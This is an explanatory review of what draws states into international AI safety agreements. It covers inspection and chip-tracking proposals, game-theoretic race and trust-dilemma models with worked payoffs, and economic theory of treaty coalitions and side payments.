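# Incentives that bring states into international AI agreements: shared views of risk, financial and technical support, and access to AI technology

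## What joining an AI agreement asks of a state

An international AI agreement is a set of rules that governments accept about how companies and public bodies in their territory build and use advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips. Governments have reason to want common rules because a model built in one country can help someone in another to write malicious code or design a weapon, and some researchers fear that people could lose control of far more capable systems. So far governments have mostly produced voluntary commitments and broad principles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for firmer agreements, identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 as the first legally binding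 international treaty on AI.

No authority can order states to join an AI agreement, so each government weighs what it would give up against what it would gain. That balance is different for the United States than for Kenya.

### Standards, monitoring and limits

Published proposals ask a state to do up to three things: adopt safety standards, accept monitoring by others, and limit what its developers build.

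Adopting standards is usually the least demanding obligation. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend sets a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk". Above the treaty's threshold, a developer would have to open its model to government testers and let auditors examine its security and risk management. A state that signs therefore needs a law requiring this and an office able to do the testing. Britain, the United States, Japan and a few others have set up such offices, known as AI safety institutes. Most states have none, and the science is young. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Countries with large AI companies worry more about losing ground to competitors. Baker, Kulp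 and colleagues observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be backing away from ambitious rules, as each government tried not to fall behind the other.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes forms of monitoring that range from light to heavy. In the lightest, a state reports on itself, as under the Paris climate agreement. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) check whether a state's regulations match an international standard, and sometimes whether the state enforces them. In the heaviest, inspectors would enter large data centres, much as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors enter nuclear plants. Proposals for AI agreements lean towards heavy monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight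 proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven, a registry of chip locations in seven, and "challenge" inspections, which other states can demand when they suspect cheating, in six. It excluded proposals without concrete verification measures, so these counts describe the stricter proposals.

Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement that nobody may release a powerful model widely before testing how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. To check compliance, inspectors or devices attached to the chips would have to establish which model, data and code actually ran in the data centre, and that no undeclared data centre was running something else. Examining the public product would not settle this. The host state would therefore have to let foreigners or their equipment near its companies' most valuable secrets, above all the model's weights, the numbers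 that encode what it has learned. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and somebody would have to pay to develop and install it.

States give up the most when they agree to limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it at monitored sites. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods. Training DeepSeek-R1, a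 Chinese model whose weights anyone can already download, took about four times as much computation as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would allow.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement the United States would cede its lead, everyone would forgo useful capabilities, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. The draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but a government could not easily confine the losses to military projects. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states that want to curb an arms competition do not want to lose the civilian ones.

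### Joining, adopting and complying

Participation means deciding to join an agreement or accept its monitoring. Adoption means writing an international standard into national law or practice, which a state can do without being a member of the body that set it. Compliance means doing in practice what the agreement or standard requires. A state can do some of these and not others. A government might adopt an AI testing standard because its own regulators find it useful, but never sign the treaty behind it. Another might sign the treaty and pass the law, but fail to comply because its testing office has no staff.

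*International Cooperation and the International Commons*, by the economist Barrett, notes that no state has to sign an environmental treaty, and that a state that has signed may still break it because no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries. Yet states mostly do keep the treaties they sign, perhaps because a damaged reputation would make it harder to enter the next one. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* argues that cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free riders rather than of enforcing compliance.

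That finding may not apply well to AI, because a government could gain far more from a secret training run than from an illegal catch of tuna. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement whose members cannot switch off one another's chips, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. So an inducement that persuades a state to sign might not be enough to keep it in compliance.

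### Free riding, and why states differ

A state free rides when it benefits from the safety that other states' restraint provides without restraining itself. If every other country tests its models carefully, the one that doesn't still faces less danger of a global accident, and its companies reach the market sooner. Every government can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody tests carefully. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer general cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that a state that takes care alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from other states' systems.

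It is an open question whether AI has this structure. A government convinced that an unsafe model would kill its own citizens has a reason to hold back regardless of what its rivals do. Another might prefer joint restraint to any other outcome but still race because it expects its rivals to. Reassurance would do more than payment to resolve this second situation, which is called a trust dilemma.

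What a state gives up by restraining AI development also depends on its position. The United States and China, whose companies currently build the most capable models, would give up a possible advantage. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months and suggests that both governments' incentives may depend sensitively on its size. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Grants and offers of AI access would do little to persuade either government, since both already have money and models. Each would want assurance that the other, and everyone behind them, was also holding back.

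Most other states have no frontier developer to restrain. They would give up little advantage by signing, but they may lack the means to carry out the rules. Ho and colleagues mention poor internet access, scarce computing power and a shortage of trained people among the obstacles that keep societies from benefiting from AI, and they warn that these obstacles go far beyond a lack of access to models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise lists capacity building, knowledge sharing and resource support as help that developing countries need. A state in this position might well join for technology, money or expertise.

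The Netherlands and South Korea do not build the leading models, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and two of the three producers of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips are Korean. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because of this concentration. An agreement that relies on such tracking needs these countries' consent, which gives them bargaining power.

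### The inducements that Ho and colleagues list

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, imagine an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help states to carry them out and perhaps monitor compliance. They count getting states to participate among its main difficulties, and suggest what might help:

- agreement about the risks that the standards and monitoring address, if not among all states then at least among the leading ones;
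- financial and technical support for carrying out the standards;
- access to AI technology or computing resources, on condition of participation;
- restrictions on importing AI from countries that the organisation has not certified, similar to the way states refuse flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a small intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has been cited as a precedent. Many states that are not full members reportedly adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interests. The only source given for this is a 2008 memorandum to the British Parliament from FATF's own secretariat, which is hardly neutral about why governments follow FATF.

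The paper claims only that shared views of risk, and financial and technical support, "may help induce" participation, and it presents as speculation the idea that access to a jointly run AI programme could draw states in. It offers reasoning and analogies for these inducements but no data on whether they work. They would also influence different states. Conditional access would matter little to a government whose companies own the technology. An import ban would not hurt a country that sells no AI abroad, whereas nearly every country wants its aircraft to be allowed to land in other countries.

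A shared view of risk is the incentive most relevant to the leading states, and Ho and colleagues expect that adoption would be hard to encourage without a global consensus on the danger. Finke draws a parallel with governments that believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk and accepted IAEA inspections, which they might otherwise have found too expensive or too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. The parallel is plausible, but Finke assumes that this belief led governments to accept inspections and does not test that assumption against other explanations.

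Later proposals add to the list. Scholefield and colleagues add a joint research programme, but think benefit sharing (wider international access to AI's benefits) and trade are more promising. Scher and colleagues mention security benefits, and economic sanctions where benefits are not enough. These are all conjectures, and each needs its own test against the evidence below, since proof that grants work would not show that chips do.

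### Hidden cheating and exposed secrets

Ho and colleagues name two fears that could keep states out of agreements to restrain AI development the way arms control treaties restrain weapons. A government may suspect that others will cheat in secret, and it may worry that inspections will expose state secrets to its adversaries.

The history of arms control bears out both fears and connects them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side look. The trouble lies in what else the visitors see. In their model one state may arm and another may monitor it. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

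δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value the deal saves the two sides compared with having no deal. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a round that has not yet succeeded. G is the advantage of being armed over being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The left side is what a cheating state stands to lose, and the right side is what it stands to gain. Inspections are the obvious way to raise τ, but inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If that knowledge shifts the balance of power far enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. In the worst case, any level of openness that would let one side verify compliance would leave the other too vulnerable.

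Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could verify. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leaders or social unrest can sometimes loosen this constraint and open the way to an agreement, as states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

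It is hard to say how severe the trade-off would be for AI. Frontier training still takes a great many chips, which makes large projects easier to track. But finding a data centre reveals little about what its chips are doing, and inspecting them closely enough to find out could expose secrets. Some proposals therefore try to limit what inspectors learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would confine inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could one day review code for compliance without leaking it. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around verification devices on or beside the chips until research advances substantially. Whistleblower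 programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government intent on hiding its activities.

### The available evidence

No treaty yet limits AI development, so the evidence on which inducements bring states into one is indirect. It includes formal models of races and treaties, experiments in which volunteers play games that imitate them, statistical studies of states that adopted FATF's standards without being members, and histories of how countries came to join treaties on ozone, nuclear power and aviation. The evidence on AI itself consists of published designs for agreements and the record, up to December 2026, of diplomacy, training programmes and the terms on which governments let chips and models cross borders.

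## Formal models of shared risk: when restraint serves a state's own interest

Ho and colleagues expected agreement about risk to matter most for the leading states. We can check that reasoning with game theory by specifying what each state gets from every combination of choices, varying the size of the danger, and seeing when restraint benefits a state. This cannot predict what governments will do, but it can show what they would have to believe about the danger, the potential gains and each other for an agreement to serve their own interests.

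Later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a competition between several teams to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

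Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and losing is worth nothing to either. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. If both take full precautions (a safety level of 1), the stronger team wins, with −0.2 against −0.4. But the weaker team can overtake it by cutting its safety to 0.7, which gives it a 70% chance of a good outcome instead of none. The stronger team has to cut its own safety in response, and this continues until the weaker team has no safety left to cut. The stronger team then wins with a safety level just under 0.2 and about an 80% chance of ruining everyone. It would have won if both had taken full precautions, so the competition has only added danger. The danger is greater when the teams are closer in capability, because the leader can't keep a safety level higher than its lead.

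### From prisoners' dilemma to trust dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the game as advocates of racing see it. Two states each decide whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
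| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoners' dilemma again. By racing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs. They argue that a mutual race is more dangerous than its advocates admit, that winning it might not bring lasting dominance, and that cooperation has its own benefits, such as a lower risk of war.

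| What one state gets | Advocates' view | Mutual race more dangerous | Victory less decisive | Cooperation more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a trust dilemma, since joint restraint now gives a state a higher payoff than racing alone. It is stable for both states to hold back, and also for both to race. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. The exact fraction means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter.

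The first revision, about danger, lowers the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, but racing remains the better choice whatever the other state does. Two governments could therefore agree completely that a race between them would be terrible and still be stuck in a prisoners' dilemma. They escape it only if each also believes that racing *alone* is worse than joint restraint, because its own project could escape control, provoke an attack, or yield less than it hoped.

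Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main assumption behind racing to build superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, is also a reason for restraint. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower any military. If so, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, rivals might go to war to stop it, and the few people in charge of it could escape democratic checks at home. These dangers grow with the military advantage that superintelligence would provide.

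Their own example shows how a government could accept all this and still race. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its system at 10%. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore faces a 10% chance of the worst outcome if it goes ahead and 20% if it doesn't, so it races despite believing in the danger. If an inspection regime cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice. Katzke and Futerman also suggest conditional commitments, in which one state credibly promises restraint if the other does the same.

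### What a leader would want for joining

A state that expects to win may refuse even a fair agreement. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate how confident of winning a state would have to be to refuse. The proposed guarantees would come from a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing or block forbidden uses.

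They imagine two blocs that already have an agreement, each wondering whether to break it in secret. Continued cooperation is worth 1. Winning a race is worth U, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let d be the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first bloc to defect wins. Defecting then pays only if

U × (1 − d) × q > 1

Aarne and Petrie take U = 1.5 and d = 10% as an example. Defecting would then serve a government's interest only if it put its chance of victory above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They argue that if inspectors or chips exposed cheating quickly, the other side could respond in time and the defector's chance would stay closer to 50%.

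The figure of 1.5 is a compromise between a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, for which U is near 1, and a state that values each extra piece of territory and wealth equally, for which U lies somewhere between 2 and 10. That range matters a great deal. The same inequality gives these minimum chances of winning:

| Value of victory (U) | 5% danger | 10% danger | 20% danger | 30% danger | 50% danger |
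|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% | 95% | never pays |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% | 71% | never pays |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% | 48% | 67% |

If the prize rises from 1.5 to 2, the danger has to rise from 10% to about a third to keep the threshold where it was. At a prize of 3 and a danger of 10%, a government would prefer an evenly matched race to the present balance, so it gains nothing from an agreement on equal terms. Defecting is never worthwhile once the danger reaches 1 − 1/U, where U is the prize. That cutoff is a third when U is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality.) They admit that "never" is unrealistic, since a state with a huge lead could give up some of it to improve safety.

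The decision to join works the same way, except that one side may start well ahead. A leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement, so it stays out. It would sign if it thought the danger was 17% instead of 10%. Otherwise the laggard has to offer concessions worth at least 0.08 to the leader, or about 0.22 if the leader's chance is 90%. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could give up a good part of its share and still come out ahead. Aarne and Petrie do not say what the concessions would be.

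They acknowledge that counting conquest as no better than extinction makes restraint look more attractive than it is. If defeat were valued at 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%. They also point out a drawback of chips that block forbidden training instead of only reporting it. A state that got around the block would gain more from cheating, because its rivals' chips would still block forbidden training.

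### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, separate defeat from catastrophe. Their two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A race won by either carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a pause carries none. Four quantities decide what they do:

- the capability gap, or how far the frontrunner leads in computing power, research and wealth;
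- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the benefit of a safe victory, so that C = 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good;
- technological uncertainty, σ, about whether and how anyone can build such a system, which makes a lead a less reliable guide to who will win.

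Each state compares C with two thresholds. Write L for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B = 0.15/σ for the boost that a state gets from cutting corners. A state will match a rival's pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1

and it will pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The second threshold is higher, since a state loses more by pausing alone. Together, the thresholds produce four "worlds". The table gives the values of C that lead to each world when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (W = 1, σ = 0.1), first for rivals that are exactly level and then for a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning.

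| World | What happens | Level rivals | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

A mutual pause becomes possible between evenly matched rivals once both think that losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Until this ratio reaches 8.9, they also need to trust each other. The two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if uncertainty doubles to 0.2, and to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage drops to 0.7. A government therefore needs less fear to hold back if it doubts that superintelligence is within reach, or expects to do tolerably well even if it comes second.

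In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is the harder state to persuade, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's it is the leader. The results differ because restraint takes a different form in each model. Aarne and Petrie's agreement gives both sides an equal, permanent share. Roussel and colleagues' "pause" is a perfectly safe contest that one state still wins, usually the frontrunner, so a laggard that pauses is mostly accepting a slower defeat. Real proposals could resemble either model. A freeze that left the United States permanently ahead would look to China like Roussel and colleagues' pause. Terms that guaranteed the weaker side a share of the benefits would lower W, and so reduce how much danger that side must perceive before it agrees.

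### When the race is already under way

In all these calculations, a state can reduce the danger by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which holding back would not help, because the rival is already accelerating and will deploy its system regardless. In simplified form, a state that races gets some chance of the prize, minus the expected loss from a catastrophe. If it waits, it gets no prize and suffers the same expected loss, because the rival's system can do it just as much damage. Since the loss is the same either way, racing is the better choice however large the catastrophe.

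Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In this model, a frightening accident would not slow anyone down. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presented as a prisoners' dilemma, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The models disagree partly because Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the choice before a race begins, while Tan studies the choice during one. They also disagree about how much one state's restraint can influence the outcome. If it makes a rival's restraint more likely, or makes the world's most advanced system less dangerous, the catastrophe no longer cancels out when a state compares deploying with holding back.

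Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race between two firms in which restraint does have that second effect. The firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a constant pace, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and it may become more likely as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research. The leading firm can therefore lower the risk by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up.

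The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single effective rate for a race that starts level with safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting joint restraint from a tie cannot hold.
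- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is.

The middle band resembles a trust dilemma. In one example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Two firms that are level each earn 0.40 in present value if they keep pace with safety research and 0.34 if they race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival is determined to race, it gives up its lead for a brief period of safety and ends up slightly worse off than if it had also raced. Faster safety research lowers the hazard needed to support restraint. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Timing matters too, because a leader that has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle may prefer to keep racing, even when the hazard is high enough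 to support restraint from a safer starting point.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder in the middle band. If rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it, after a delay, a firm can race unobserved and build a lead before anyone responds. Where the highest possible hazard is still below (1 − g)α, joint restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Where the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, restraint survives any delay, and where the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, openness does not help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the firms could shorten the delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that knowing a rival's progress can increase the danger because a team that sees it is narrowly behind is tempted to cut corners. In their model, teams choose once and cannot punish anyone afterwards, whereas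 Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by racing, but only if they see it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but the firms in their model care only about profit. By their reasoning, a government that also valued its citizens' lives would find restraint easier to sustain. But a government would also care about military position, which their profit formula leaves out, and it might conceal a project for much longer than a company can delay a product.

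### Paying for the inspections

Unlike these models, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) includes the cost of checking whether the other side is cheating. It also adds a stage in which states decide whether to take part. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both states race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or advance in secret. A state that discovers a breach in time can restart its own programme.

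Gan assumes that countries face a prisoners' dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. A country that breaks a pause therefore gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time. With a 32% chance of timely detection, breaking the pause has an expected value of about 2.5, the same as keeping it. That is enough to deter a government that compares expected values, although about two in three attempted breaches would still succeed.

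Each country must also gain more from pausing than it loses to monitoring, or it won't sign. Pausing together gives each a payoff 1.5 higher than racing. At the start of a pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, which leaves time to discover a breach. Adequate monitoring at that point lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, so both still gain from the agreement.

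This changes over time because both countries go on accumulating chips during the pause, so a secret programme launched later would catch up faster. It would take 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 if it began after two. A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit after 18.9 months, even though neither country has broken the rules and the visible gap between them has not changed. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. The problem is worse between near equals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not reach an agreement at the basic monitoring cost.

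Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier to reach, either. In the example above, Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause. If those chances are instead 80% for a race and about 2% for a long pause, an agreement is possible only between months 6 and 10. Before then, a leader would rather keep pausing than restart a race, even after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to respond is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after some months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. When the danger is low, with a 28% chance of catastrophe from a race, the agreement brings so little benefit that it lapses almost at once.

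Gan counts only money and effort as costs of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors may also learn things that make their host easier to attack. Including that risk would raise the cost of monitoring and could make it equal its value much sooner.

### When only one side believes in the danger

Modelers chose nearly all of these payoffs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values the game places on survival and strategic control. The payoffs would also have to reflect what governments believe about the danger, whatever the true danger is. Roussel and colleagues accept that perceptions drive decisions, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. Those signs mostly reflect the views of scientists and the public, and what governments think is a separate empirical question. Governments also don't act as single decision-makers.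 Roussel and colleagues mention the American election cycle, which rewards short-term choices that may run against the country's long-term interest. Nearly all the models have two players, so they leave out free riding by third states. With many states, fear alone is less effective at producing restraint, and side payments and trade penalties become relevant.

Most of these models also assume that both states see the danger the same way. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their thresholds suggest what would happen if each state applied its own estimate of C, the cost of losing control, and knew what the other would do. If two rivals are evenly matched and one puts the cost at 1, below the 1.6 at which it would match a pause, that state races whatever the other does. If the other puts the cost at 5, it would join a mutual pause but would not pause alone, so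 it races too. It would pause alone only if it put the cost above 8.9, and the sceptical state would then take advantage by racing.

That makes persuading the less worried government more useful than alarming the more worried one further. If persuasion fails, the worried side may have to offer concessions to get an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, suppose the leader sees no danger and gives itself a 75% chance of winning a prize of 1.5. It values racing at about 1.13, so it wants concessions worth 0.13 on top of an equal share of 1. A laggard that puts the danger at 30% expects only about 0.26 from a race, so it has a strong reason to offer them.

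A government that understood this might try to get better terms by hiding how worried it was. That would be a mistake in a trust dilemma, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. Seeing that a rival is afraid is one of the better reasons to expect its restraint.

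## Economic theory of payments, exclusive benefits and trade penalties

Free riding is harder to prevent among ten or 190 states than between two rivals. Economists have studied this problem in pollution treaties for three decades. To last, such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving it or breaking its rules. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built two models of these treaties and found in both that a treaty does little better than states acting separately when many countries share a resource.

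### Why a coalition stops at four

Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 3.5 in profits and capabilities but makes all ten states safer, which is worth 1 to each. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998). A state that acts alone loses 3.5 and gains only 1, so none does. If all ten restrain their developers, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

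Suppose the states that sign a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group, while the rest decide alone. Three signatories would not bother to restrain anyone, since each would end up with 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. Larger groups would:

| States in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
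| 10 | 6.5 | (none) | 9 |

A treaty of four states is stable because it would collapse if any member left. A fifth state has no such reason to join. The four will continue without it, so it gains 4 by staying out but only 1.5 by signing. Each of the six outsiders gains eight times as much as each member, and the world gains 26 out of a possible 65.

The ten states could try to keep everyone in the treaty by threatening to abandon it if anyone left. But if one left, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by abandoning the treaty, so nobody would believe the threat. Game theorists have shown that patient players can sustain cooperation through threats in groups of any size. Barrett points out that this result assumes the players cannot renegotiate, which governments often do. If they can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible with as few as three players.

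Large treaties can be stable in this theory, but mostly when their members gain little from them. If restraint cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten states would stay in, because nine could not profitably continue without the tenth, but each would gain only 0.5. A greater danger does not necessarily lead to a larger treaty. If restraint still cost 3.5 but each state's restraint were worth 2 to every state instead of 1, two states would gain from a treaty and a third would stay out. Free riding ends only when a state's own restraint is worth more to it than the 3.5 it costs, and the state would then restrain itself without a treaty.

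In reality, states also choose how much to do. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models this choice, assuming that each further step of restraint costs more than the last. Members of a larger treaty demand more of one another because more states benefit from each one's effort. A state that leaves a treaty of *m* members saves (m − 1)²/2 but loses m − 1, because each remaining member also does a little less. The saving exceeds the loss when the treaty has more than three members. Neither the cost of restraint nor the size of the harm affects this threshold.

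*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on these agreements and reports that stable coalitions typically have two or three members, and at most four under the usual assumptions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calls this the "small coalition paradox". Many treaties have far more members, and some explanations for this are less pessimistic than others.

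Large treaties are shallow. More states can accept a treaty if its members give only partial weight to one another's gains when they set the terms. In Harstad's model, full weight supports three members and a weight of one-fifth supports eleven. Each of the eleven does as much as each of the three would have done, so the larger treaty achieves more in total, although its members do only a fifth of what would be best for them as a group.

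Another explanation is that governments think ahead. Suppose a treaty has five members, and states that leave cannot return. If one leaves, another will follow, because a treaty of four is unstable in this model. A member that foresees this stays. The same reasoning makes treaties of eight, thirteen and twenty stable, though not those in between. But it requires governments to predict how many others would leave after them, which is difficult. Grabisch and colleagues also find that a cost of leaving can enlarge the stable coalition. In the ten-state example, an exit cost above 2.5 would keep everyone in, but a state could avoid it by never joining.

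### Paying states to join

A side payment seems an obvious remedy. When a fifth state joins the treaty of four, each existing member gains 1, or 4 in total, while the newcomer loses 2.5. The four could pay the newcomer 2.5 to cover its loss, and each would still have 0.875, up from 0.5 before it joined.

However, each of the four paying states would rather leave or be the state that gets paid. If one leaves, the other four still have a reason to continue, and the state that left gets 4. The payment therefore makes the fifth state willing to join but gives the payers no reason to stay. Barrett concludes that compensating payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain.

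Payments help more when states differ. Suppose one of the ten is rich and exposed, and values each state's restraint at 4. It would restrain itself without a treaty. It would gain another 36 if the other nine also restrained themselves, and it could pay them to do so for a little over 2.5 each, or about 22.5 in total. Harstad cites earlier work by Barrett in which very unequal countries can form a large coalition only with transfers, but also cites a model by Hoel and Schneider in which transfers lead to more pollution.

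If two states are rich and exposed to the same risk, each would like the other to pay to reduce it. Barrett sees this problem in the payments under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. In his interpretation, the payments turned the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions into one of getting them to pay poorer countries to cut theirs, so the free riding was now among the donors.

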